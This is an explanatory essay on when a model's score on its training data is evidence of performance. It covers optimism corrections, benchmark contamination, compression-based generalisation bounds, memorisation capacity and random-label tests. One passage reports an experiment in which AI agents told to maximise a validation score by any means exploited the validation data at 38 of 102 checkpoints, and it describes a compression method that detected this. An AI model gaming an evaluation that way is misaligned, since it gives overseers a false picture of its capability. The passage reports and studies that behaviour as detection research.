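# When a model's score on its own training data is evidence of performance, and when it is not

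## What a score on training items can and cannot show

In machine learning, developers build a program by adjusting it to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. The resulting program is called a model, and it could be a spam filter, a recogniser of handwritten digits or the large language model behind a chatbot. The examples it learns from are its training set, and each one is a training item. Developers normally judge the finished model on a separate test set, which contains examples of the same kind that the model has never learned from in any wording, because a model can succeed on a training item simply by having stored the answer. Language models now learn from so much of the internet that published tests often end up in their training data, so whether a score on training items is still useful, and for what, has become a practical question.

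### Two error rates and the gap between them

A model f is trained on a set of items, each a question x with its right answer y. The training error is the share of these items on which f(x) differs from y. The true error is the share of new items from the same source that the model can be expected to get wrong. Computing the true error exactly would take an endless supply of new items, so developers estimate it from a test set.

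Test items can be used to estimate a model's error because the model is already finished when it is tested on them. *Generalization*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains that measuring the error of a finished model is no harder than estimating any other average from a sample. A model that gets 100 of 1,000 fresh items wrong has an estimated error of 10%, with a standard error of about one percentage point, regardless of how the model works internally. The same calculation is not valid for training items, because the training procedure selected this model from all the possible ones for doing well on those items.

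In 1986, the statistician Bradley Efron used the term "optimism" for the amount by which a model's training error understates its error on new data. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (Lei, 2025) attributes this gap to noise in the training data, which affects both which model is produced and how that model scores when it is evaluated on the same data.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions under which a measured error is a good guide to the true error. The evaluation data must be independent of the model, the items must be drawn independently from a single source, and there must be enough of them. A score on training items violates the first condition. But the conditions are sufficient, not strictly necessary. Some dependence between the model and the test data is tolerable, though it widens the error margins,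 so some training scores may still be informative.

### How holding items back became the rule

The problem is older than machine learning. Psychologists of the early twentieth century used regression equations to predict outcomes such as job performance from test scores, and they judged an equation by the correlation between its predictions and the outcomes. In 1931 Selmer Larson warned that this correlation was likely to be "deceptively large" in the sample used to fit the equation. It would shrink on a second sample, and theorists supposed that it would shrink more if the equation had more variables. *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (de Rooij, Pratiwi and colleagues, 2019) reprints Larson's warning and a 1951 passage in which Edward Cureton gave the modern explanation. Least-squares fitting, Cureton wrote, "fits the errors as well as the systematic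 trends in the data". Charles Mosier, who spoke at the same symposium, held that weights fitted to one sample must be tested on another. To avoid wasting half the data, he proposed what statisticians now call two-fold cross-validation, which splits the data in two and tests the equation fitted to each half on the other half.

Engineers who built pattern recognisers came to the same rule. *The Design and Analysis of Pattern Recognition Experiments* (1962) treats design and testing as consecutive stages and uses a different set of sample patterns for testing. But a 1973 textbook, quoted in the *Datasets* chapter of *Fairness and Machine Learning*, describes early work with very small samples in which researchers designed and tested a classifier on the same data. The textbook calls this mistake "testing on the training data".

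The advice against testing on training data became an enforced norm mostly because of money. In the mid-1980s funders were wary of artificial intelligence because its results had fallen short of its promises. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, proposed to grade speech recognisers on shared datasets. One of these was TIMIT, which holds 6,300 utterances by 630 speakers and was already split into training and test data when its prototype came out in December 1988. The computational linguist Kenneth Church later called the arrangement "glamour-and-deceit-proof". A few years after TIMIT, *Natural Language Parsing as Statistical Pattern Recognition* took the ban on testing with training data for granted and criticised a subtler breach, which was to split one body of text at random. This makes the test data as similar to the training data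 as possible, which raises the apparent performance of any method prone to overfitting.

All this assumed that somebody controls what goes into training. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems argues that large language models ended that assumption: they learn from barely curated crawls of the web, so evaluators neither know nor control what a model has already seen. Hence the worry about contamination, the presence of test items, or versions of them, in the training data. It can happen to careful developers. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of Olmo 3, an open language model whose makers had filtered out test items by standard methods. At least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles on which those makers report results, was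 in there word for word. (They have since corrected it.)

### The lookup table

One of the simplest possible learners stores every training item with its answer. Given a question, it returns the stored answer if there is one and guesses otherwise. A one-nearest-neighbour classifier does the same, except that instead of guessing, it returns the answer to the most similar stored item. For a training item, the most similar stored item is the item itself, so both learners return the stored answer. Their training error is therefore zero, provided no two identical questions have different answers, and this can be worked out before collecting any data.

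If the right answers are coin flips, the table still scores 100% on its training items but 50% on fresh ones, because there is nothing to learn. The same sort of learner does much better on MNIST, a classic test of handwritten digit recognition with 60,000 training images. A leaderboard from February 1999 lists a close relative of the table, which consults several neighbours, at 5.0% errors on the test images, compared with 12.0% for a simple linear classifier. The one-neighbour version has a perfect training score on both the coin flips and the digits, so that score is not evidence of either good or bad performance on fresh items.

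A model has memorised an item, in the sense that matters for evaluation, if its success on that item depends on having trained on it. The nearest-neighbour classifier stores every training item, but it doesn't necessarily memorise them all in this sense. We can check this by deleting one stored item and classifying it again. With coin flips, the answer will now be wrong half the time. With digits, it will probably be wrong about one time in twenty, judging by the 5% error on fresh images, because the next most similar image nearly always shows the same digit. The classifier's success on most of the digit images therefore didn't depend on having stored them. Contamination is also distinct from memorisation, because it means only that a test item was in the training data, which may have had no lasting effect on the model's answer.

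The word "interpolation" can refer to two different features of this example. Learning theorists use it for exact fit, which means zero training error, as when a curve passes through every plotted point. Exact fit can be easy to achieve, since some polynomial of degree nine or lower passes through any ten points with distinct horizontal positions, whatever their heights. In everyday use, to interpolate is to estimate a value that lies between known ones. People who object that a language model "only interpolates" usually mean this second sense. They are claiming dense coverage, which means that a region has so much training data that every test item there has a close neighbour in the training set.

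Exact fit means that the model matches every training point, and dense coverage means that new points fall close to training points. Either can occur without the other. The coin-flip table fits its training points exactly, but nearby training points don't help it predict new ones. A straight line through a thousand scattered points misses most of them, even though any new point falls among the old ones. *Towards certification* (2024), a guide to validating neural networks for industry, uses a related geometric idea, the convex hull of the training inputs (the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all). Lying inside the hull is a weaker condition than dense coverage, because a test input can be inside it and still be far from every training item. The guide also warns that test items extremely similar to training items pull the test error towards the training error.

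### Five claims for one number

Much of the disagreement about exposed test items comes from people defending different claims with the same score. At least five are in circulation:

- recall: the model can give the right answers to these very items;
- success on fresh items of the same kind;
- success on a different benchmark, that is, another standard test meant to measure the same ability;
- rank: this model is better than that one;
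- inability, usually drawn from a low score: the model cannot do tasks of this kind.

According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, inferring a broad ability directly from performance on specific items. Under Freiesleben and Zezulka's scheme, a measurement implies a conclusion only together with added assumptions, and each further conclusion needs its own assumptions and evidence for them.

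Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short narratives. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by just as much on the half the model had not seen, while accuracy on a separate set of detective puzzles stayed flat. They call this shallow generalisation, meaning a gain that reaches unseen items of the same benchmark but not related benchmarks. The flat result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Olmo 3 scored 28% on the detective puzzles, where guessing would score about 24%, and a test that hard might not register a modest improvement. Still, the MuSR score alone could not have shown that the gain failed to transfer.

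Training scores can also misrank models by rewarding memorisation. Dive into Deep Learning describes two students preparing for an exam. One memorises the answers to past papers, while the other learns the patterns and gets 90% on any exam. The memoriser wins with 100% if the exam reuses old questions, but the order may well reverse if the questions are new.

### When a score supports a claim

A score supports a claim only if the score would probably have been different had the claim been false. This is close to what the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo calls severity. Mayo (2025) argues in *Severe Testing* that data must not only agree with a hypothesis but also come from a procedure that was likely to expose the hypothesis if it was wrong. The lookup table's score is not evidence of success on fresh items, because the table would have scored 100% whether or not it could answer them.

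The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a score supports a claim. It is the probability of the observed score if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds on the claim by this ratio gives the updated odds. If a high score has probability 0.9 whether or not the model generalises, the ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1, and the score should not change our belief that the model generalises. If a model that does not generalise would instead reach that score only 5% of the time, the ratio is 0.9/0.05 = 18, which turns even odds into 18 to 1 and so raises a prior of 50% to about 95%.

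Real cases tend to fall between these two. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) describes a benchmark score as an unknown mix of true generalisation and the use of contamination. Suppose an evaluator assigns probability q to the answers having leaked into training and been memorised. If they were, a model scores high with probability 0.9, whether or not it generalises. A model that does not generalise then has an overall probability of scoring high of 0.9q + 0.05(1 − q), where 0.05 is its probability of scoring high without memorised answers.

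| Chance that the answers leaked and stuck | Chance of a high score without generalisation | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% | Belief, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 18 | 95% | 67% |
| 10% | 0.135 | 6.7 | 87% | 43% |
| 30% | 0.305 | 3.0 | 75% | 25% |
| 100% | 0.9 | 1 | 50% | 10% |

The numbers are only illustrative, but the drop near the top of the table does not depend on these particular numbers. When the ratio starts high, a modest suspicion of leakage removes most of it.

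Mayo objects to relying on the ratio alone for two reasons, and both apply here. The first is that the alternative may leave out relevant possibilities. Seeing a single white swan favours "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black" by an infinite ratio, but it hardly tests the 90% figure. Similarly, 90 right answers out of 100 on a four-option test are vastly more probable from a capable model than from random guessing, but that comparison leaves out the lookup table. The alternative has to cover every way the claim could be false, including the possibility that the model stored the answers.

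Her other reason is selection. If a model that does not generalise has a 5% chance of a high score on one attempt, the best of twenty independent attempts will be high about 64% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is at most about 1.6. Mayo's Bayesian opponents hold that, once the data are in, only their probability under the competing hypotheses matters. One can accept this and still hold that the datum here is that the best of twenty attempts was high, rather than that one attempt was high.

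The ratio also depends on which claim is being tested. The table's perfect score is excellent evidence of recall, since a program unable to produce those answers would not have produced them. Exposure to the items can even make a low score stronger evidence of inability, because a capable model that has seen the answers is less likely to fail. According to *Testing for Overfitting* (2023), performance on training data can reveal underfitting, a failure to capture the pattern at all, but cannot by itself reveal overfitting. A low score can also result from a badly posed question or too few examples to learn from, and an evaluator has to rule out such explanations before concluding that the model cannot do the task.

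## Models too limited to memorise their data

A lookup table gets a perfect training score because it can store every answer. A straight line fitted to a thousand points has only two parameters (numbers set by training), its slope and its height, so it cannot fit the random error in each point. If it still passes close to most of them, the points probably lie near a line, and new points from the same source should lie near it too. Statisticians made this reasoning exact for simple models, and learning theorists have since extended it to models with billions of parameters.

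Even a model too limited to memorise its data can fit some of the noise, which makes its training score somewhat too good. The University of Edinburgh course notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* compare linear regression with a baseline that predicts the same constant for every item. The regression can never do worse than the baseline on the training data, even if the data are pure noise, because setting its slopes to zero turns it into the baseline. Some other setting will almost always fit slightly better. So we can't use training error alone to choose between the two unless we know how large the regression's unfair advantage is.

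### The optimism of a fit

Efron's optimism is exactly that advantage, and it has a simple formula if we measure error by the squared distance between prediction and label instead of by the share of mistakes. Suppose each label yᵢ is a true value f(xᵢ) plus random noise with mean zero and variance σ². A model trains on n such items and predicts ŷᵢ for item i. Now imagine a second set of labels yᵢ*, at the same inputs but with new noise. The expected squared errors on the old and new labels are:

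- E(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² = E(yᵢ²) − 2E(yᵢŷᵢ) + E(ŷᵢ²)
- E(yᵢ* − ŷᵢ)² = E(yᵢ*²) − 2E(yᵢ*)E(ŷᵢ) + E(ŷᵢ²)

For the new labels, the middle term splits into a product because the new noise had no influence on the fit. Old and new labels have the same distribution, so when we subtract, everything cancels except 2[E(yᵢŷᵢ) − E(yᵢ)E(ŷᵢ)]. This is twice the covariance between a label and the model's own prediction of it. Averaging over the items gives

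optimism = (2/n) Σ Cov(yᵢ, ŷᵢ).

The covariance measures how much the prediction for an item follows the noise in that item's own label. It is zero for a model that ignores the labels. The lookup table predicts the stored label, so every covariance equals σ² and the optimism is 2σ². Half of this optimism comes from the noise in the stored label and half from the noise in the new one. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) point out in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* that the formula needs no assumptions about the fitting procedure.

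Dividing the sum of covariances by σ² gives the degrees of freedom of the fit. For least-squares regression with p parameters and no redundant inputs, this equals p, so the optimism is 2σ²p/n. The optimism grows with the number of parameters and shrinks as the number of items increases.

### Correcting the training error

Two criteria from 1973 add the optimism back. Mallows's Cp is the training error plus 2σ²p/n. Akaike's information criterion (AIC) is minus twice the log-likelihood of the data plus twice the number of parameters. If the noise is Gaussian with known variance, AIC is Cp multiplied by n/σ², plus a constant, so the two criteria rank models in the same order.

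If the true relationship is linear, with n = 1,000 items and noise variance 1, even the true function has an expected error of 1. The regression's expected error is 1 − p/n on its training data and 1 + p/n on new labels at the same inputs.

But a fresh item normally has a new input as well as a new label. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, prove that for least squares the error on new random inputs is never smaller than the error on new labels at the old inputs. When the inputs follow a normal distribution and the linear model is correct, the extra error is exactly (σ²p/n)(p + 1)/(n − p − 1). Generalised cross-validation, which Craven and Wahba introduced in 1978, approximates the total error on new inputs by dividing the training error by (1 − p/n)², which does not require σ².

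| Parameters | Training error | Error on new labels, same inputs | Error on new random inputs | Generalised cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 900 | 0.10 | 1.90 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 2.00 | no finite value | 0/0 |

With 10 parameters, the training error is close to the error on new inputs. With 500, it is only a quarter of that error, but it is still informative because we know how far it falls short and can correct for it. With 1,000, this no longer works. Every exact fit has a training error of zero and, as Patil and colleagues show, the same n degrees of freedom, so we cannot use the classical correction to tell a smooth exact fit from a wild one.

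These corrections are also less reliable than they look in the table. Rosset and Tibshirani calculate that at p = n/2, estimating the noise instead of knowing it makes the variance of the corrected error about 16 times as large. If the true relationship isn't linear, generalised cross-validation in effect assumes that the misfit grows by a fixed factor on new inputs. Rosset and Tibshirani see no general reason to believe this, although the estimate did reasonably well in their simulations. When they drew the inputs from a heavy-tailed distribution, the extra error was considerably higher than the formula implies.

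### The correction on neural representations

In *More Than a Toy*, Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) tried generalised cross-validation on features from modern image-recognition networks. They described each image by how a small change in each network parameter would affect the network's outputs, a description known as the empirical neural tangent kernel. They fitted a ridge regression to these features, which is least squares with a penalty λ on large coefficients.

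Such a description has far more features than there are images, so 1 − p/n would be negative. The ridge version replaces 1 − p/n with the average of λ/(λ + λ̂ᵢ), where λ is the penalty and λ̂ᵢ measures how much the training images vary along direction i. A direction uses almost a full degree of freedom if its variation is far above the penalty, and almost none if it is far below. How much the model can memorise therefore depends on the penalty as well as the number of parameters.

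Across five pairings of a dataset with a network, over many training-set sizes and penalties, more than 90% of the errors predicted by generalised cross-validation were within 0.09 of the actual errors, in both absolute and relative terms. The correlation between predicted and actual error ranged from 0.979 to 0.999. For a rival measure based on the size of the coefficients, the correlation ranged from −0.79 to −0.48, so that measure tended to predict higher error where the actual error was lower. Generalised cross-validation also stayed accurate when training error was far below test error, which is the case that matters most here.

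The result applies to regression on a frozen network, though, not to training the network itself. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, the regression misclassified 19.0% of test images, compared with 15.9% when the whole network was free to adapt. The predictions were also somewhat less accurate when the penalty was small, and the guarantee Wei and colleagues prove weakens as λ shrinks. At λ = 0 the formula becomes 0/0 again, so they define its value as the limit as λ falls towards zero. The useful information is then how fast the training error approaches zero as the penalty does, since every exact fit has zero training error.

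### Counting the possible models

A cruder argument does without squared error, noise variances and degrees of freedom. Take a single model that somebody chose before seeing the data. Hoeffding's inequality says that on n independent items, the probability of its measured error falling more than ε below its true error is at most exp(−2nε²). Now let training pick any model from a list of M that somebody wrote down in advance. The probability that at least one model on the list looks too good by more than ε is at most M times as large. Setting M·exp(−2nε²) equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for ε gives

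ε = √[(ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

With probability at least 1 − δ, every model on the list has a true error no more than ε above its training error. The bound therefore applies to whichever of them training produces.

The bound can be understood in terms of compression. If 1,000 bits are enough to pick out a model, the list has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries and ln M is about 693. With 100,000 training items and 95% confidence, ε is √(696/200,000), or about 0.059. A model with 10% training error then has a true error of at most about 16%. The calculation doesn't use the number of parameters, so a huge network gets the same bound if 1,000 bits are enough to describe it.

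A more general version gives each model h a prior probability P(h) and replaces ln M with ln(1/P(h)), which gives a smaller gap for models with short codes. Either way, the code must be fixed before anyone sees the data. Otherwise we could name the lookup table "A" and claim that it takes one letter to describe. With a code fixed in advance, describing a table of 100,000 coin flips generally takes at least one bit per flip, and at that size the formula allows a gap of 59 percentage points. Perfect training accuracy then guarantees nothing, since guessing is wrong only 50% of the time.

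Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested the compression idea experimentally. They had AI agents do machine-learning research, repeatedly tuning models against the same validation set (items held back for comparing candidate models). A second agent compressed the recipe for the best model into a prompt of a few dozen tokens (words or pieces of words). A fresh agent then rebuilt the model from that prompt and the training data alone. Across eight datasets, models rebuilt from 32-token prompts largely reproduced the original performance.

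They also gave some agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched items, and this advantage disappeared after compression. Compressing and rebuilding identified the checkpoints that exploited the validation data with 100% sensitivity and 91% specificity.

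So a score on heavily reused items can still be good evidence if the recipe that produced the model is short. Strictly, the guarantee covers the rebuilt model, not the original. It also requires that the agent rebuilding the model know nothing about the validation items beyond what the prompt conveys, which is hard to be sure of when the agent is a language model trained on web data and the dataset is public, like CIFAR-10.

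### Bounds for language models

The same reasoning can in principle show that a language model has learned something general from its training text, but the model is so large that a short enough description is hard to get. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) therefore restricted training so that only a small set of numbers could change. The model predicts one token at a time, and neighbouring tokens are not independent, so they counted whole documents as items, which leaves far fewer of them.

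Their best guarantee for a compressed model with the architecture of GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) was that it predicts the next token wrongly at most 96.41% of the time, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. For the same architecture trained normally, the guarantee was vacuous, meaning that random guessing would satisfy it. The result proves that a language model generalised, but the compressed model it covers often wrote ungrammatical text and would be of little practical use.

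Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, derived a bound that counts tokens instead of documents as data points. Having 1.2 trillion tokens in the denominator allowed much longer model descriptions. For versions of Meta's LLaMA2 models with parameters rounded to about two bits each, the upper bounds on next-token error were 47.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 58.3% for the 70-billion-parameter model.

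The formula gives a gap of roughly 6 points for 14 billion bits and 20 points for 140 billion. Most of the 47.5% is therefore the model's error on the text it was measured on, rather than the gap the formula adds. The larger model gets the weaker guarantee because its description is ten times as long, not because anyone observed it to generalise worse.

The token-level bound covers new continuations of contexts in the training text, but not new contexts, such as fresh test questions. Lotfi and colleagues argue that predicting new continuations still requires generalisation, since many different tokens can follow most contexts.

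In another experiment, the researchers trained small models either on number sequences that follow a rule or on random ones, then rounded the parameters more and more coarsely. The models lost the random sequences far sooner. This fits the idea that memorised items take up most of a description, while general patterns take up little.

In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) bounded the loss that developers train on, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. This loss is measured in nats, and a loss of L nats is the uncertainty of choosing among e^L equally likely tokens. They studied models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation.

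In the worked example, with three bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000, the gap between the training loss and the loss on new tokens is at most about 1.8 nats. The training loss is around 2 nats, comparable to choosing among 7 tokens. The loss on new tokens is therefore guaranteed to be at most about 3.8 nats, comparable to choosing among 45 tokens, while guessing over the whole vocabulary gives about 11 nats. The bound is far from vacuous, but the gap it allows is nearly as large as the training loss.

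The example also shows why the bound can improve as models get larger. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, a larger model needs a longer description but is trained on proportionally more data. Its losses also vary less from token to token, and rounding its parameters degrades it less. Finzi and colleagues also estimate that the information in a model grows only roughly with the square root of its parameter count, which would make the description shrink relative to the data. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain why the models are so compressible.

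In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) have since found much shorter descriptions of models. A student model generates candidate training samples, a stronger teacher model selects among them, and the code records only the selections. Each selection takes few bits when the two models nearly agree, so the length of the code depends on how much the student learned rather than on how many parameters it has. For compute-optimal language models, the code takes about one bit per parameter, and the resulting bounds are tighter than those from four-bit rounding, even ignoring any harm from the rounding.

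*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends the approach to training after pretraining, in which the model is rewarded for answers that can be checked and are correct. In this case, only the change to the pretrained model needs to be described.

### Measuring capacity in bits

A description length is an upper limit on what a model has stored. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the storage directly. They trained small GPT-style models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each sequence carries 704. The sequences have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The number of bits a model has memorised is the information in the data minus the bits needed to encode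 the data using the model.

As the dataset grew, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters memorised at most about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 sequences. Across models, the maximum averaged 3.51 bits per parameter at the usual 16-bit precision and 3.83 at 32-bit, which is where the headline figure of about 3.6 comes from. Doubling the precision raised capacity by less than 10%, so most of the extra bits were not used to store data. These figures are lower limits on capacity, because training may not find the best way to store the data.

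Other studies have produced estimates lower than 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites the 3.6 figure alongside an earlier estimate of about 2, which Allen-Zhu and Li obtained using made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method of Morris and colleagues to random labels in another family of small transformers and got about 0.8. For rough calculations, the evidence probably supports only a range of one to four bits per parameter.

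Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment on web text with duplicates removed. Models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. With still more data, this memorisation fell and performance on new text improved. One theory is that a model without room for every passage has to save space by sharing information between passages.

They also prompted the models with the beginnings of passages and counted how often the models produced the exact continuation. With large training datasets, the models still completed some training passages exactly, but at almost the same rate as passages they had never seen. In these experiments, then, having trained on a passage gave the models almost no advantage in completing it, and a score on the training data would have been close to a score on new text.

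### Why a benchmark still fits

A modern language model's training data far exceed what it can memorise, but it could still have memorised a benchmark. Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At an estimated capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 training tokens. This extrapolates a long way, since the estimate comes from models with at most 20 million parameters. If the model's loss is 2 nats (2.9 bits) per token, it would need 2.9 bits of storage per token to reproduce text exactly, so it could memorise at most about one part in 1,500 of its training data.

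A model that can memorise only one part in 1,500 of a 15-trillion-token corpus can still memorise 10 billion tokens. A benchmark of a million tokens would take up about 3 million bits, or 0.01% of the model's capacity. Storing only the answers would take even less, since the answers to 10,000 four-option questions fit in 20,000 bits. Limited capacity therefore restricts how much of the corpus a model can memorise on average, but places almost no restriction on how much it can memorise of any small part, such as a benchmark.

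The generalisation bounds have the same weakness, because they also concern averages over the training text. A million tokens are one fifteen-millionth of this corpus, and predicting all of them perfectly would lower the model's average training loss by about a ten-millionth of a nat. So the bound would be just as true and tight whether or not the model had memorised the benchmark.

A benchmark is also not a random sample of the corpus. Morris and colleagues removed duplicates, so their models had roughly equal exposure to every passage. Popular test questions may appear on the web many times, and repetition affects what a model retains.

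When a model is trained further on the benchmark itself, most of the other data that would compete for its capacity is gone. Developers often train only an adapter, a small set of new parameters attached to a frozen model. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports a capacity of 2.00 bits per trainable parameter for an adapter on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, and notes that the true capacity may be higher. At that rate, an adapter with a million parameters, tiny by current standards, could in principle store the answers to a million four-option questions.

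## Models that fit every training item exactly

A model with enough capacity can reach zero training error, where the classical corrections for optimism no longer work. Image-recognition networks often do so in ordinary training, and many still perform well on new images.

### The random-label experiment

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained networks with the same architecture and training settings on two versions of CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. One version had the correct labels, and the other had every label replaced with a random one, so no network trained on it could be expected to get more than about 10% of new images right. The results below are for networks trained without regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage overfitting, such as a penalty on large parameters.

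| Network | Parameters | True labels: training accuracy | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Perceptron with three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

Training accuracy is nearly the same in all six runs, while test accuracy ranges from 10% to 86%. A perfect training score therefore doesn't show whether a network has learned to recognise objects or has stored 50,000 arbitrary answers. It also can't be used to rank the networks trained on the true labels, since the perceptron and Inception both score 100%.

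The course of training also gave little sign that the labels were random. Fitting them took longer only by a small constant factor, and the researchers didn't have to retune anything. When they randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network learned 95.20% of the random labels. With dropout and a penalty on large parameters, two common regularisers, it still learned 91.18%.

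*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the random-label experiment counts against the idea that large networks succeed because training only ever reaches a small set of simple models. If the set were small, training error would have to stay close to true error. Networks trained on random labels cannot avoid failing on fresh images, so they would also have failed on the training images, but they did not. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct items described by d numbers each. For CIFAR-10, cropped as in their experiments, that is only about 102,000 weights.

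The experiment shows that these networks can memorise everything, but not that they do so when the labels are correct. As with the nearest-neighbour classifier on digits, the error on fresh images roughly estimates the share of training images the network would get wrong if it had not trained on them. For Inception that is about 14%, but this estimate comes entirely from the test score, not the training score.

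### Good and bad exact fits

In the previous section's linear regression example, with 1,000 items and noise variance 1, the error on fresh items grew without limit as the number of parameters approached 1,000. With more parameters than items, infinitely many settings of the coefficients fit the data exactly, and the usual choice is the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Zhang and colleagues show that gradient descent, the standard training method, reaches this setting in a linear model if the coefficients start at zero.

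*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) derives its error for large datasets. If the inputs are independent with equal variance, the expected squared error on a fresh item is approximately

σ² + r²(1 − n/p) + σ²/(p/n − 1),

where n is the number of items, p the number of parameters, σ² the noise variance and r² the sum of the squared true coefficients. The first term is the noise in the fresh label. The middle term is the part of the true relationship that n items are too few to determine. The last term is the damage from fitting the noise in the training labels, and it shrinks as p grows, because the fit spreads the noise over more directions. With r² = 5, the example continues like this:

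| Parameters | Training error | Error on fresh items |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.10 | 10.1 |
| 1,000 | 0 | no finite value |
| 1,100 | 0 | 11.5 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 5.6 |

The error on fresh items can fall, rise to a peak where the model first fits the training items exactly, and then fall again, a pattern known as double descent. The training error is zero everywhere past the peak. However, none of the exact fits in this table is good. Always predicting zero would give an error of 6, and the noise alone accounts for 1.

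Exact fits can do much better when the data have more structure. In another model from the same paper, the labels depend on a few hidden variables, and each measured feature is a noisy mixture of those variables. The test error then keeps falling as features are added beyond the peak, and with enough features the best ridge penalty is close to zero, even if the labels contain some noise.

Noise in the features gives each training item a component that it shares with almost no other item. The model can use this component to fit the error in the item's label. A new item doesn't have the component, so fitting the error this way hardly affects the model's prediction for it. That prediction is roughly what the model would give if it had been trained with a ridge penalty. This is one way to get benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts well.

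Zhang and colleagues fitted the labels of the MNIST digits exactly with a kernel model, which makes predictions from the similarities between items. It misclassified only 1.2% of the test images, and adding regularisation did not help. On CIFAR-10, exact fits had a test error of 46% when the model used raw pixels and 17% when it used features from an untrained network. So a model that fits its training data exactly can have almost any true error, and to learn more from the training data we have to calculate something other than the training error.

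### Adding random labels on purpose

In *RATT* (Randomly Assign, Train and Track), Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021) turned the random-label experiment into a test of a model's performance. A developer takes extra unlabelled items from the same source as the training set, labels them at random and adds them to the set. After ordinary training, the developer checks how many of the random labels the model has learned. A lookup table would reproduce all of them. If the model does well on the correctly labelled items but has not learned the random labels, it must have found a pattern that extends beyond individual items.

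Their Theorem 1 covers tasks with two classes. Let n be the number of clean items and m the smaller number of randomly labelled ones. Let E_clean be the model's error on the clean items, and E_random the share of random labels that it does not reproduce. If training finds the classifier with the fewest errors on the combined set, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ E_clean + (1 − 2E_random) + (√2·E_random + 2 + m/2n)·√(ln(4/δ)/m).

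The middle term is zero if the model ignores the random labels, because it will then disagree with about half of them, and 1 if it learns them all. The last term accounts for chance variation in the sample. The formula does not include the number of parameters.

Suppose a model gets 2% of 100,000 clean items wrong and fails to reproduce 47% of 10,000 random labels. The middle term is 1 − 2 × 0.47 = 0.06. At 95% confidence, the last term is 2.715 × 0.0209, about 0.057. The true error is therefore at most about 0.02 + 0.06 + 0.057 = 0.137, or 13.7%.

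The proof relies on about half of the random labels being wrong, although nobody needs to know which. With two classes, a model that rejects a wrong label must be giving the right answer, so its error measured against wrong labels equals its accuracy on those items. The model has been trained to accept the wrong labels in its training data, so it should reject them less often than it would reject wrong labels on fresh items. Its true error is therefore at most one minus its error on the wrongly labelled training items, apart from chance.

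To prove this step, Garg and colleagues consider the classifier that would be best if the wrongly labelled sample were replaced with an endless supply of such items. This ideal classifier does not depend on the particular sample, so its error should be about the same on the sample and on the endless supply. The trained classifier does at least as well as the ideal one on the actual training set, and no better once the endless supply replaces the wrongly labelled sample. The clean part is the same in both comparisons, so the trained classifier's error on the wrongly labelled sample can't be much higher than its error on fresh items with wrong labels.

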